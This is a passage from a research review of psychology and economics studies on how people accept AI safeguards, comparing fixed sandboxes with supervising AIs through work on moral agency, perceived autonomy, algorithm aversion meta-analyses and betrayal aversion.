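For a pure accident with the greatest possible harm, the equations give a wrongness of 0.58 for the low-agency machine, 0.41 for the high-agency machine and 0.37 for the human. If the harm is fully intentional, the figures are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.96. So people judged the high-agency machine much as they judged a human, and they judged it less harshly than the low-agency machine for accidents but more harshly for deliberate harm. Describing the machine as having more experience made no consistent difference.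 The equations include only terms that held up in two versions of the analysis, so they are simpler than the full results.

This is better evidence about agency in machines than the mediation analyses, but participants judged whether Alice had acted wrongly, not whether she should have been in charge. People may judge a machine as they would a human without wanting it to have the job. If the equations apply to oversight at all, they suggest that perceived agency makes people judge a supervisor less harshly when it seems to have blocked someone by accident and more harshly when it seems to have done so on purpose, with the switch at an intention score of about 0.53. An agentic overseer that cancels a command has normally done so on purpose, and the person it stopped may well rate the intention high, so the equations give some indirect support to the hypothesis. People may also simply find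 an autonomous machine threatening, a possibility that *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tests separately.

### An objection to maximising

People may object to how machines decide rather than to their lack of a mind. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, propose that people expect an algorithm to maximise, meaning that it picks whichever option scores best on a chosen outcome and ignores everything else. When 707 people rated how a health insurer's decisions would be made, they rated an algorithm as more likely to maximise than a human employee, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

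Dietvorst and Bartels then had 1,605 people imagine they were customers of the insurer, which was changing how it decided which prescriptions to cover. They rated how likely they were to switch to another company, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.10 if a new employee would decide and 2.91 if an algorithm would. If the insurer trained the employee to decide only by weighing measurable costs and benefits, the employee's average rose to 2.66. The same training raised the algorithm's average only to 3.08, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to work that way.

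Training the employee to maximise therefore closed about 70 per cent of the gap between employee and algorithm. This is hard to explain if people object only to the absence of a mind, because the trained employee still had a complete human mind. Mind still seems to matter, since customers preferred the maximising employee to either algorithm. Some may also have taken an insurer's costs and benefits to mean its own profits. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report a similar pattern from four studies with 2,604 participants. People expect AI systems that give moral advice to be more utilitarian (more concerned with the best overall result), and they distrust advisers who reason this way.

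The maximising explanation does suggest that people would prefer the sandbox to the supervising AI, but for a different reason from the one in the hypothesis. A sandbox works like a plain prohibition rather than a maximiser, and Dietvorst and Bartels note that people often put prohibitions such as "do no harm" ahead of good results. A supervisor with the goal of preventing damage looks much more like a maximiser, and users might worry that it would sacrifice their work to that goal. Dietvorst and Bartels leave open whether fixed moral constraints would make an algorithm acceptable. They doubt that anyone could list all the constraints needed, because moral rules are numerous and people disagree about them.

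### Enforcing rules that somebody else has made

People are much more accepting of an AI that only enforces existing rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked people about companies that had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking that the company kept to ethical standards. In the study with the largest effect, 299 people read about a bank and rated whether the checking was appropriate and whether they would bank there. The AI scored 5.24 out of 7 and the human 4.21 (d = 0.73). The AI also scored higher on the appropriateness questions alone, which Nyilasy and colleagues had adapted from Bigman and Gray. In three other studies, which measured willingness to buy shoes, milk or T-shirts, the AI's advantage was smaller (d between 0.21 and 0.42).

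Participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives, and Nyilasy and colleagues think this explains the preference. But the researchers had deliberately given the humans a financial reason to cheat, such as executive pay tied to profit. An honest human official with nothing to gain might have done as well as the AI. The researchers also told some participants that the AI or human had previously put money before ethics, and expected this to remove the AI's advantage. Instead, willingness to buy fell by about the same amount for both, and the small advantage remained. Participants still suspected the human more of ulterior motives, so the experiment neither confirms the explanation nor rules it out.

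*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews evidence that people feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does, perhaps because they don't suspect the machine of intending it. It also reports that the groups who feel most at risk from biased human decisions seem the least averse to letting machines decide. Having no motives of its own is one way a machine lacks a mind, and in these cases that seems to count in its favour.

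The last study by Nyilasy and colleagues comes closer to comparing rules with discretion. They told 302 people about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Half were told that the company had adopted outside rules and needed someone to apply them, and the other half that it had no rules yet and needed someone to work out what they should be. Participants rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying rules and 34.5 for making them (d = 0.34). People were more favourable to the AI when it was restricted to existing rules, but even then they leaned slightly towards the human.

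This study still doesn't test a fixed limit. The AI in both roles was called Evalu8, which the earlier studies had introduced as "self-learning", and Nyilasy and colleagues measured suspicions about motives rather than perceived agency. The alternative to applying rules was writing the company's ethics, which is more ambitious than a supervising AI's usual job of judging individual cases. The study suggests that people want humans to set the standards and care less about who applies them.

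### Does a fixed limit decide anything?

How far Bigman and Gray's findings apply to a sandbox depends on whether people think a sandbox makes decisions. Bonnefon and colleagues distinguish "explicit" moral machines, which have to resolve moral dilemmas, from "implicit" ones, whose actions merely have morally relevant consequences. A content moderation system that has to balance free speech against harm is explicit, and the classifier that blocked the pharmacist's question about paracetamol is close to it. A sandbox is at most implicit, because it can disrupt someone's work but never weighs one person's interests against another's.

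Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people judge implicit machines mainly on performance, and by strict standards. In one German survey, people believed that human experts' predictions about loan defaults or reoffending are wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. A fixed limit that often blocks harmless work could therefore be unpopular even if nobody sees it as a moral decision maker.

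Ordinary people may draw the line elsewhere. Suppose that Jason's hospital barred operations on children without a parent's consent when the risk of death exceeded 3 per cent, and that its booking software refused to schedule them. The software would reject Jason's operation, and he would probably be paralysed for life. Some people would say that the software had decided his fate, while others would say that the hospital had done so when it adopted the rule, much as viewers of Heider and Simmel's film blamed the small triangle, not the door, for locking the large triangle in.

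Bigman and Gray's results count against the hypothesis if people think the limit itself decides. People presumably see even less agency in a sandbox than in CompNet or HealthComp, so they should find it even less fit to decide and prefer a supervising AI that can at least consider that nobody could reach the parents.

If people think the hospital decided, the software's lack of a mind doesn't disqualify it, because humans made the decision in advance. People would direct any anger at the hospital. They could then accept the limit more readily than a supervising AI, partly because they see little agency in the limit and so don't think it made the decision. Acceptance would be high for mere tools, lower for machines that seem to decide with only part of a mind, and high again for humans. An experiment that compares only humans with deciding machines would detect the higher acceptance of humans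 but not the drop in acceptance from tools to deciding machines.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking people, just after a sandbox blocks them, who made the decision. Bigman and Gray asked participants the same question about the surgery, but only to exclude those who hadn't read the story properly.

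## Does describing an AI as autonomous make people feel threatened?

People might dislike a supervising AI because it could do something dangerous that nobody told it to do, which is a simpler reason than doubting its fitness to make moral decisions. If they have this worry about a supervising AI but not about a sandbox, the hypothesis could hold even though people also object to machine decisions because machines lack a mind. The closest tests vary AI autonomy, meaning how far an AI acts, or is described as acting, independently and on its own goals.

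Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all four, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. When they described one AI as autonomous, people rated AI in general as slightly more harmful but didn't become more willing to ban advanced AI.

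### An assistant called Corion

All participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the first experiment, about half of the 254 participants read seven statements describing Corion as autonomous, for example that it "can turn themselves on at any time" and "acts completely independently from others in the world". The rest read the opposite of each statement, for example that it "cannot turn themselves on ever".

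In the example that followed, the autonomous Corion switches itself on when a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, abandons its calculations to read about wind and heat, and keeps reading for a long time. The other Corion stays off until somebody turns it on for a new calculation. Everyone then read the same story about Corion's working day, in which the boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop.

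Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Corion had capacities such as controlling itself and deciding its own goals, which is close to what other researchers call agency. The average rating was 75 when Corion was described as autonomous and 12 when it was not, a Cohen's d of 3.20. This means a random reader of the autonomous description would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other description about 99 per cent of the time.

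Describing the AI as autonomous raised perceived harm by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7 (d = 0.28). Perceived harm was the average agreement with three statements, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". With an effect of this size, a random reader of the autonomous description would give a higher harm rating than someone in the comparison group only about 58 per cent of the time. Support for bans was the average agreement with three other statements, such as "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans". The groups differed by 0.12 on this measure, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

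Participants fully accepted that Corion chose its own goals, but this hardly changed how dangerous they thought AI was. This may be partly because Corion uses its freedom to read about the wind, which harms nobody, and because the story about overtime invites sympathy. The autonomous description also made participants agree more that AIs deserve respect and decent treatment (d = 0.44), a somewhat larger effect than the one on perceived danger. People would probably feel less sympathy for a supervising AI that had just cancelled someone's work.

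### A smaller effect in a larger sample

The second experiment described Corion as either sentient, with senses, feelings and moods, or not sentient. Describing it as sentient raised perceived harm by 0.32 and support for bans by 0.30. But participants also inferred that a sentient Corion was more autonomous (d = 1.64), so it wasn't clear whether its sentience or its autonomy worried them.

Pauketat and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In one, with 741 people, they labelled the facts as being about autonomy or sentience. In the other, with 1,451 people, they dropped the labels in case these clashed with people's existing ideas of sentience.

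Once participants had separate information about Corion's autonomy, autonomy raised perceived harm in both experiments and sentience no longer did in either. This is the best support for the hypothesis in the four experiments because it links the threat to agency, not just to having a mind. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth.

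The published results for the two combined experiments give effect sizes as partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, once the analyst has set aside the variation due to the other factors:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

In the largest experiment, whether the description presented Corion as autonomous accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in how autonomous people thought it was (partial eta squared = .62), but only 0.3 per cent of the variation in how harmful they thought AI was (partial eta squared = .003). Almost all the variation in perceived harm was between people who had read the same description.

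With two groups of about equal size, partial eta squared converts to Cohen's d as follows:

d ≈ 2 × √(partial eta squared / (1 − partial eta squared))

The unrounded value for perceived harm is .0028, which gives a d of about 0.11. The table shows how much the autonomous description raised each rating, in Cohen's d. The figures for the two combined experiments were converted this way.

| Experiment | People | Perceived autonomy | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
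|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | 3.20 | 0.28 | No significant change |
| Autonomy and sentience, with labels | 741 | 3.32 | 0.24 | No significant change |
| Autonomy and sentience, without labels | 1,451 | 2.55 | 0.11 | No significant change |

The effect on harm in the largest experiment was only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.043). The apparent decline from 0.28 to 0.11 may be due to chance, since the first estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.25. The average of the three estimates, weighted by sample size, is roughly 0.17, which is a small effect.

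### Why support for bans did not change

The questionnaire asked about bans that had little to do with an assistant that does calculations, such as bans on AI-enhanced humans and on developing sentience in AI. Still, the scale reflects worry about AI, because people who saw more harm also supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

These correlations suggest that if describing Corion as autonomous affected support for bans only by making AI seem more harmful, the effect on bans should be about half the effect on perceived harm. In the first experiment, the expected effect on bans would be 0.14, and the observed effect was 0.12. In the largest experiment, the expected effect would be 0.06, and the observed effect was almost exactly zero. The largest experiment has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so a substantial effect on bans is unlikely, but a very small one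 is still possible.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that what people believe about a single AI may have little effect on their policy preferences. This is plausible because reading a page about an imaginary assistant gives people little reason to change their minds about what governments should forbid. How threatened people feel by an AI may therefore not predict which policies they support. For example, someone who finds autonomous AI threatening may want stricter oversight of it but not mind if another AI does the overseeing.

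### How many people a new study would need

Suppose a researcher wants to show one group a supervising AI and another group a sandbox, and compare how threatened they feel. The study needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

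The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For an effect of 0.28, the formula gives 200 people per group. For the effect on harm in the largest Corion experiment, it gives 1,300 to 1,400 per group, depending on how one rounds d. Two groups of that size would include about as many people as all four Corion experiments combined. The average effect of 0.17 would require about 550 per group. The first Corion experiment had about 127 per group, so it had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.28.

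Even these numbers may be too low, because few real systems differ as much in perceived autonomy as the two versions of Corion. If the supervising AI and the sandbox differed in perceived autonomy by a d of 1, and threat rose in proportion at the rate found in the first experiment, the effect on threat would be a d of about 0.09, which would take some 2,000 people per group to detect. But threat may not rise in proportion to perceived autonomy. Describing Corion as sentient changed perceived autonomy only half as much as describing it as autonomous did, yet it raised perceived harm by about the same amount. Perhaps a modest amount of perceived autonomy is enough to worry people, and more adds little to their worry.

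There are also reasons to expect a larger effect in a study of oversight. Participants in the Corion experiments rated the harm from robots and AIs in general, and most people have already formed opinions about that from years of news and films. Ratings of Corion itself might have changed much more. Corion was also an assistant that couldn't stop anyone from doing anything, whereas an overseer can block the person judging it. Researchers should therefore ask participants how threatening the particular safeguard seems, and run a pilot before choosing a sample size. If they use a question as general as the one in the Corion experiments, they should plan for more than a thousand people per group.

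The wording is a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Pauketat and colleagues included spontaneous action in an unpredictable world in their description of autonomy. An autonomous Corion is therefore less predictable, and people may worry about its unpredictability rather than its agency. Comparing the sandbox with a supervising AI bound by a written code would reduce this problem.

### Robots that can ignore commands

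An earlier experiment did find an effect on opposition to robotics research, which is close to a policy view. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed participants in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks, presenting the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow commands. People who saw the autonomous robots were more opposed to the research, felt more threatened by robots in general and had more negative attitudes towards them.

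Złotowski and colleagues distinguished realistic threats (to jobs, resources and safety) from identity threats (to what makes humans distinctive). Autonomous robots increased both. In mediation analyses like Bigman and Gray's, both kinds of threat helped explain opposition to robotics research, though realistic threats were often the stronger explanation. These analyses show only a correlation between threat and opposition.

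Disobedience is probably the most important difference from the Corion experiments. A robot that can ignore an order is more obviously dangerous than an assistant that takes up reading. The policy questions also differed. Watching alarming robots gives people a more direct reason to oppose robotics research than Corion gives them to support a ban on AI-enhanced humans. Opinions about AI may also have been easier to change in 2017, before ChatGPT, when most people had thought less about the subject. Finally, the 2017 result comes from a single experiment, while three experiments found no effect of autonomy on support for bans.

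The 2017 experiment is closer to oversight in one respect, because a supervising AI sometimes has to override people, as when it cancels a command a developer wants to run. But the experiment doesn't show how people would compare a supervising AI with a sandbox. It compared robots that could refuse people's instructions with robots that followed them, whereas a supervising AI and a sandbox can both block a developer's command.

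A robot that shows initiative without disobeying may not bother people. In *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021), 163 German students imagined coming home to a social robot called VIVA. In one version, VIVA detects their nod, greets them and offers to play music. In the other, it waits until they say its name and then plays the music they ask for. Students liked the more autonomous robot better (5.18 against 4.76 out of 7) and trusted it no less. They were no more or less willing to live with it, and only about a quarter of the whole sample wanted to live with VIVA.

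This was a weak test of autonomy, since students perceived only slightly more of it in the robot that took the initiative (d = 0.26), although the difference had been large in a pilot study, and VIVA still asks before playing anything. The students' own lists of advantages and drawbacks are perhaps more informative. Among the drawbacks, privacy and data security came up 143 times; loss of independence, such as coming to depend on the robot, 81 times; and a realistic threat, such as the robot becoming autonomous, 22 times. A questionnaire that covers only harm to future generations would miss most of these students' worries, and constant monitoring by a supervising AI could easily raise the same privacy concern.

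In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), people rated an AI that offered unrequested help as more of a threat to themselves than one that waited to be asked (2.70 vs. 2.37, d ≈ 0.24). Greater threat was associated with less willingness to adopt the AI. The same was true of human helpers, for whom the gap in threat between unrequested and requested help was wider. Unrequested help may suggest that the recipient can't cope, which would bother people whether it came from a colleague or a program. A supervisor that corrects someone suggests much the same thing more bluntly. But a sandbox also acts without being asked, so the extra threat from the supervisor would depend on whether people see its intervention as a judgement on them.

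### Less autonomy may mean more rigidity

Making a safeguard less autonomous may give people another reason to dislike it. De Freitas, Agarwal, Schmitt and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, reviewed research on why people resist AI and sorted the reasons into five groups. People may resist AI because it seems opaque, emotionless, rigid or too autonomous, or because it isn't human. A sandbox has little autonomy, but it is very rigid.

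*Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (Haslam, 2023), a general account of the review by one of its co-authors, explains that people feel autonomous systems threaten their need for control and safety, but distrust rigid systems for being unable to learn or adapt to the individual. To make a system seem less autonomous, designers can make its movements more predictable and leave people some control. To make it seem less rigid, they can show that it learns and adapts, or call it "machine learning" instead of an "algorithm". These remedies conflict because the more a safeguard adapts, the harder it is to predict.

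Suppose a coding agent needs a public dataset from a server that its sandbox doesn't allow. The sandbox blocks the connection just as it would if the agent were sending out passwords. A supervising AI could recognize that the download is harmless and allow it. The developer might prefer the supervisor in this case, but prefer the sandbox when the supervisor cancels something for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A survey that described only the danger of an AI acting on its own would make the sandbox look better than it is in daily use.

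Autonomy and rigidity don't always trade off. A supervising AI bound by a written code could seem both too autonomous and too rigid, while a trained classifier that can tell a harmless download from a dangerous one might seem neither. But a classifier is more opaque than a sandbox. When a sandbox blocks a connection, a developer can explain why by pointing to the list of permitted servers.

The review covers tools that people can choose to use, and people may mind rigidity less in a safeguard. They want a music service to learn their tastes, but they may want a safeguard to treat everyone alike, especially if they suspect that others would get exceptions from a flexible one. Haslam also warns that giving people too much control over an AI can make its decisions worse. The harm is more obvious with a safeguard, because a developer who can freely adjust the sandbox can also open the connection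 it was meant to block.

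## How strong is algorithm aversion, and does it differ between tools and agents?

Hundreds of experiments have compared how people respond to an algorithm and to a human doing the same job. On average, people slightly prefer the human, but the preference varies so much between situations that the average is a poor predictor for any one of them. A more important question for oversight is whether people like an AI less when it acts on its own than when it works like a tool. Some evidence suggests they do, but nearly all of it comes from comparisons with humans.

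### From aversion to appreciation

The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice round, each participant saw the model's results, their own, both or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

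People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in this task, and nearly twice as large in another, ranking US states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. In the first study, they rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who had not seen its results. Seeing their own larger mistakes barely affected their confidence in themselves. Even people who had watched the model beat the human chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, a difference that was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

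Other researchers often cite this paper as showing that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Their own experiments measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

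In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, the algorithm group moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, and the other group moved 30% (d = 0.42). At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the same advice from people. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected participants to rely more on the advice from people.

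The two papers are compatible, since people seem to trust algorithms reasonably well until they see them fail. Dietvorst's later work found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. A developer who is sure that a blocked command was harmless is in much the same position, whether a supervising AI or a sandbox blocked it, because the alternative is the developer's own judgment. But the developer might lose less confidence in the sandbox, because it only enforced its boundaries, while the supervising AI misjudged the command. These experiments did not test that comparison.

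### A small average and a wide spread

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on a common scale, found that people respond slightly better to humans than to AI on average. The scale is Cohen's d, and a negative value means that people responded better to the human. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average d of -0.21. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effects from about 119,000 people and found -0.15. With differences this small, a randomly chosen rating of an AI would still be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44 to 46 per cent of the time. Bigman and Gray found gaps several times larger in decisions about parole, surgery and drone strikes.

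Individual results vary widely around the average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output for the Zehnle meta-analysis, gives a 95 per cent prediction interval from -1.20 (a very strong preference for humans) to 0.78 (a strong preference for AI). The true effect in a new setting would probably lie within this range.

Some of this variation is related to the date of the studies. The average was -0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and -0.12 for those since 2020, and recent judgements of competence and performance show no aversion. The newest studies in the data appeared in 2023, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

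Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the evidence for individual signs of realism is weaker. Aversion was a little weaker when researchers measured behaviour (-0.14 against -0.23) or gave participants a real incentive (-0.16 against -0.22), but slightly stronger in field settings, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance in behaviour than in attitudes once they accounted for other features of the studies. It's therefore unclear whether people would object to a safeguard less in real use than in a survey.

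### Two questions that predict the direction

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) tries to explain why some studies find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. According to its Capability–Personalization Framework, people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating somebody as an individual. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) uses skin cancer diagnosis as an example. Patients may prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel the diagnosis has to take account of their own circumstances.

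The meta-analysis covered 442 effects from 163 studies. Where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people preferred the AI (d = 0.27). Everywhere else they preferred the human (d = -0.50). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations in an analysis that leaves out eight extreme results:

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
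|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | -0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | -0.47 | -0.36 |

One unfavourable answer is apparently enough to produce aversion, and a second does not increase it. The framework does better than some obvious alternatives, since no combination reliably predicted appreciation when the researchers replaced one or both questions with how analytical or emotional the task was. But even when both answers are favourable, the supplement's 80 per cent prediction interval runs from -0.14 to 0.67, so some settings would still produce mild aversion.

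This evidence overlaps with studies described earlier, as the supplement includes the papers by Dietvorst, Logg, and Bigman and Gray. The framework therefore mostly reorganises existing results and still needs testing on new ones.

### Advice, action and autonomy

Li and colleagues addressed the difference between tools and agents most directly. They reasoned that people judge a tool by its usefulness and cost, and an agent more as they would judge a person, including by how much control it takes from them. They sorted the characteristics of AI systems by whether they matter because people see AI as a tool or because they see it as an agent, and estimated how each characteristic changes acceptance of AI relative to a human.

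The clearest result is that people accepted "performative" AI, which acts with little or no human intervention, less than advisory AI, which makes recommendations that people can ignore. The difference was 0.335 in the full analysis, which accounts for other features of the AI, the task, the participants and the study. Li and colleagues expected this because an AI that acts for people may weaken their sense of autonomy, the feeling that their actions are their own choice.

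A supervising AI and a sandbox both block commands without asking anyone, so this result isn't evidence against the AI in particular. It suggests that people would prefer an advisory safeguard to either one. Such a safeguard would warn the developer and leave the decision to them.

Human involvement, meaning how much the user takes part in or oversees the AI's work, made no measurable difference (0.048). Li and colleagues had expected people to find involvement a nuisance with a tool but reassuring with an agent. The two reactions may have cancelled out, or neither may matter much.

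Two other characteristics were also expected to have opposite effects on the acceptance of tools and agents. People should prefer a general-purpose tool but a specialist agent. They preferred general-purpose AI (0.278), which is consistent with seeing it as a tool. People should also want tools to be free but take an agent's price as a sign of quality. AI that cost money was more acceptable (0.368), which is consistent with seeing it as an agent, but only eight effects involved a cost, and the result depended on a few of them. These tests don't establish that people generally see AI as a tool or as an agent.

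The evidence on anthropomorphism (a human-like appearance or way of speaking) is even weaker. Anthropomorphism lowered acceptance by 0.376 in Li and colleagues' full analysis, but only 18 of the 287 effects involved human-like AI, and the difference was not significant when they examined it alone. Zehnle's data show the opposite pattern, with an average closer to zero for human-like AI (-0.07) than for other AI (-0.23), but this difference wasn't significant either.

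Zehnle's comparison of autonomy levels favours the hypothesis more. Aversion was -0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and -0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. The difference of 0.23 was highly significant. According to *Not all AI is created equal*, an account from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, people trust AI more when they can override its decisions or opt out. If that is why limited autonomy helps, having very little autonomy doesn't make the sandbox much more acceptable, because the program or person it stops can't override it.

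None of this evidence measures perceived agency, because the researchers themselves classified the AI systems as tools or agents. Li and colleagues leave direct tests of whether seeing an AI as a tool or an agent affects acceptance, and how, to future work. Across these studies, no one randomly assigned AI systems to be advisory or autonomous, so studies of autonomous AI may also differ in how serious the task was or how well the AI performed. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that the analyst has recorded.

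### Why two meta-analyses disagree about robots

A robot has a body and moves by itself, so it usually looks more like an agent than an algorithm does. If people dislike agency in machines, they should dislike robots most. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative average for AI labelled as a robot (-0.83), compared with -0.24 for algorithms, -0.22 for assistants and -0.17 for systems. But Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms.

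The two results measure different things. The average of -0.83 covers robots in whatever tasks the studies used, and rests on only 13 of the 440 effects. Qin and colleagues reported what strengthens appreciation separately from what strengthens aversion, so their robot result appears to apply only to tasks where AI already had the advantage. Robots could be especially welcome in those tasks and still be unpopular on average.

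The two sets of studies probably also covered different kinds of robot. Zehnle and colleagues sorted AI by four labels, while Qin and colleagues distinguished only tangible robots from intangible algorithms. Qin and colleagues' set included hotel and restaurant service, and MIT Sloan gives restaurant robots as its example of AI that people appreciate. Carrying plates is a simple job in which few diners need personal treatment.

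Research on service robots supports this explanation. *The Robot Human Paradox* (Oliveira Santini, 2025) combined 147 effects and found that robots generally produced less positive emotions and intentions than human staff did. But robots did better than humans when the service was embarrassing or practical, and were more effective in simple services than in complex ones. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analysed robots, chatbots and algorithms separately and found that conditions that help one type don't necessarily help the others, and can even hurt them.

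Aversion also depends on which human the AI is compared with. In Zehnle's data, it was -0.27 when the AI stood in for an expert and almost exactly zero when it stood in for a non-expert. A meta-analysis that compares robots with waiters and algorithms with doctors could easily make robots look more popular than algorithms, even if people felt the same about both. So the disagreement about robots doesn't show whether people mind agency, and neither result is much evidence about a safeguard that has no body.

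### A spending limit and a suspended account

Qin and colleagues used the capability and personalisation test to explain choices between AI and humans, so applying it to safeguards is an extrapolation. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy office supplies with a payment card that declines any purchase above 500 dollars. A machine checks prices against a limit more reliably than a person who has to do it all day. Personal circumstances normally don't matter, since the buyer is an AI and the limit is the same for every purchase. The test therefore predicts that people would prefer the automatic limit to an employee who checks each price.

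Suppose a payment company's AI suspends a customer's account because several transactions look fraudulent, but she made them while abroad arranging a parent's funeral. Even if she accepts that AI is better than people at detecting fraud, she will probably want a person to consider her situation. The framework predicts aversion here, and Zehnle's figures for different fields are consistent with this. Aversion was -0.45 in legal and public safety settings and -0.40 in social welfare, but only -0.12 in operations and management, which is closer to buying office supplies.

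These two examples differ in both what the safeguard decides and how it works. Swapping their mechanisms separates these differences. For example, the payment company could replace its AI with a fixed rule that locks any account after three disputed payments in a month. The rule has less agency, but it would lock the account regardless of the funeral, whereas an AI could at least read the customer's explanation. If people want personal treatment, they may like the rule even less than the AI, contrary to the hypothesis.

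The office could also replace its 500-dollar limit with a supervising AI that judges whether each purchase is sensible. Personal treatment still hardly matters, so the framework's prediction depends only on perceived capability, not on perceived agency. People might expect the AI to catch more waste than a fixed limit, or to make mistakes a limit can't make. The framework predicts that they will prefer the fixed limit only if they expect it to do the job better.

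### What comparisons with humans leave out

Li and colleagues included only studies that compared AI with humans, and the other two meta-analyses likewise measure responses to AI against responses to humans. The effects for autonomous AI and for simple algorithms come from different participants, tasks and human alternatives, so subtracting one from the other does not reliably measure the difference between responses to a supervising AI and to a sandbox. Changing the human alternative from an expert to a non-expert shifts the result by about 0.27, more than the 0.23 difference between limited and extensive autonomy.

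Most of these studies also concern advice or services that people can refuse. Qin's list does include research on hiring, policing and the assignment of work, where the person affected has little choice. Even there, the usual question is whether a human or an AI should make the decision, and people can prefer a machine to a human checker while still resenting the check. A developer can't ignore a sandbox that has just cut off a connection, whereas the participants who guessed a stranger's weight could ignore the algorithm and risk only a worse chance in a raffle for ten dollars.

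## Is a restriction easier to accept when nobody seems to have chosen it?

When a safeguard blocks a harmless command, the developer loses the same amount of time whether a supervising AI or a sandbox blocked it. The loss may still feel worse if something chose to block the command. Economists and psychologists have tested this idea by imposing the same loss or limit on people and varying whether somebody chose it. Most of these experiments compare a person with chance, so they apply only indirectly to a choice between two machines. But they keep the outcome constant, which studies of algorithm aversion often don't.

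### The price of being betrayed

People are less willing to take a risk when the bad outcome would come from another person's choice than when it would come from chance. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) measured this betrayal aversion with 145 students. Each decision maker could take a sure 10 dollars or a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. In one version, a second participant chose the outcome of the gamble. She received 15 dollars if she gave the decision maker 15, and 22 if she left him with 8, so she had a reason to betray him. In another version, a marble drawn from a bowl determined the outcome, and the second participant received the same amounts but made no choice. A third version used the marble and had no second participant.

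Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked decision makers for their minimum acceptable probability, the lowest probability of winning 15 dollars at which they would take the gamble. The real probability was already fixed. In the marble versions it was 29 per cent, the share of second participants who had been generous. Anyone whose minimum was higher than the real probability received a sure 10 dollars, and everyone else gambled. Because an answer couldn't change the real probability, nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

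Somebody who cares only about average winnings should accept the gamble once it is worth 10 dollars:

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10, so p = 2/7, or about 0.29

| What decided the outcome | Second participant | Decision makers | Average minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Paid, and chose | 31 | 0.54 |
| A marble | Paid, but didn't choose | 29 | 0.32 |
| A marble | None | 25 | 0.37 |

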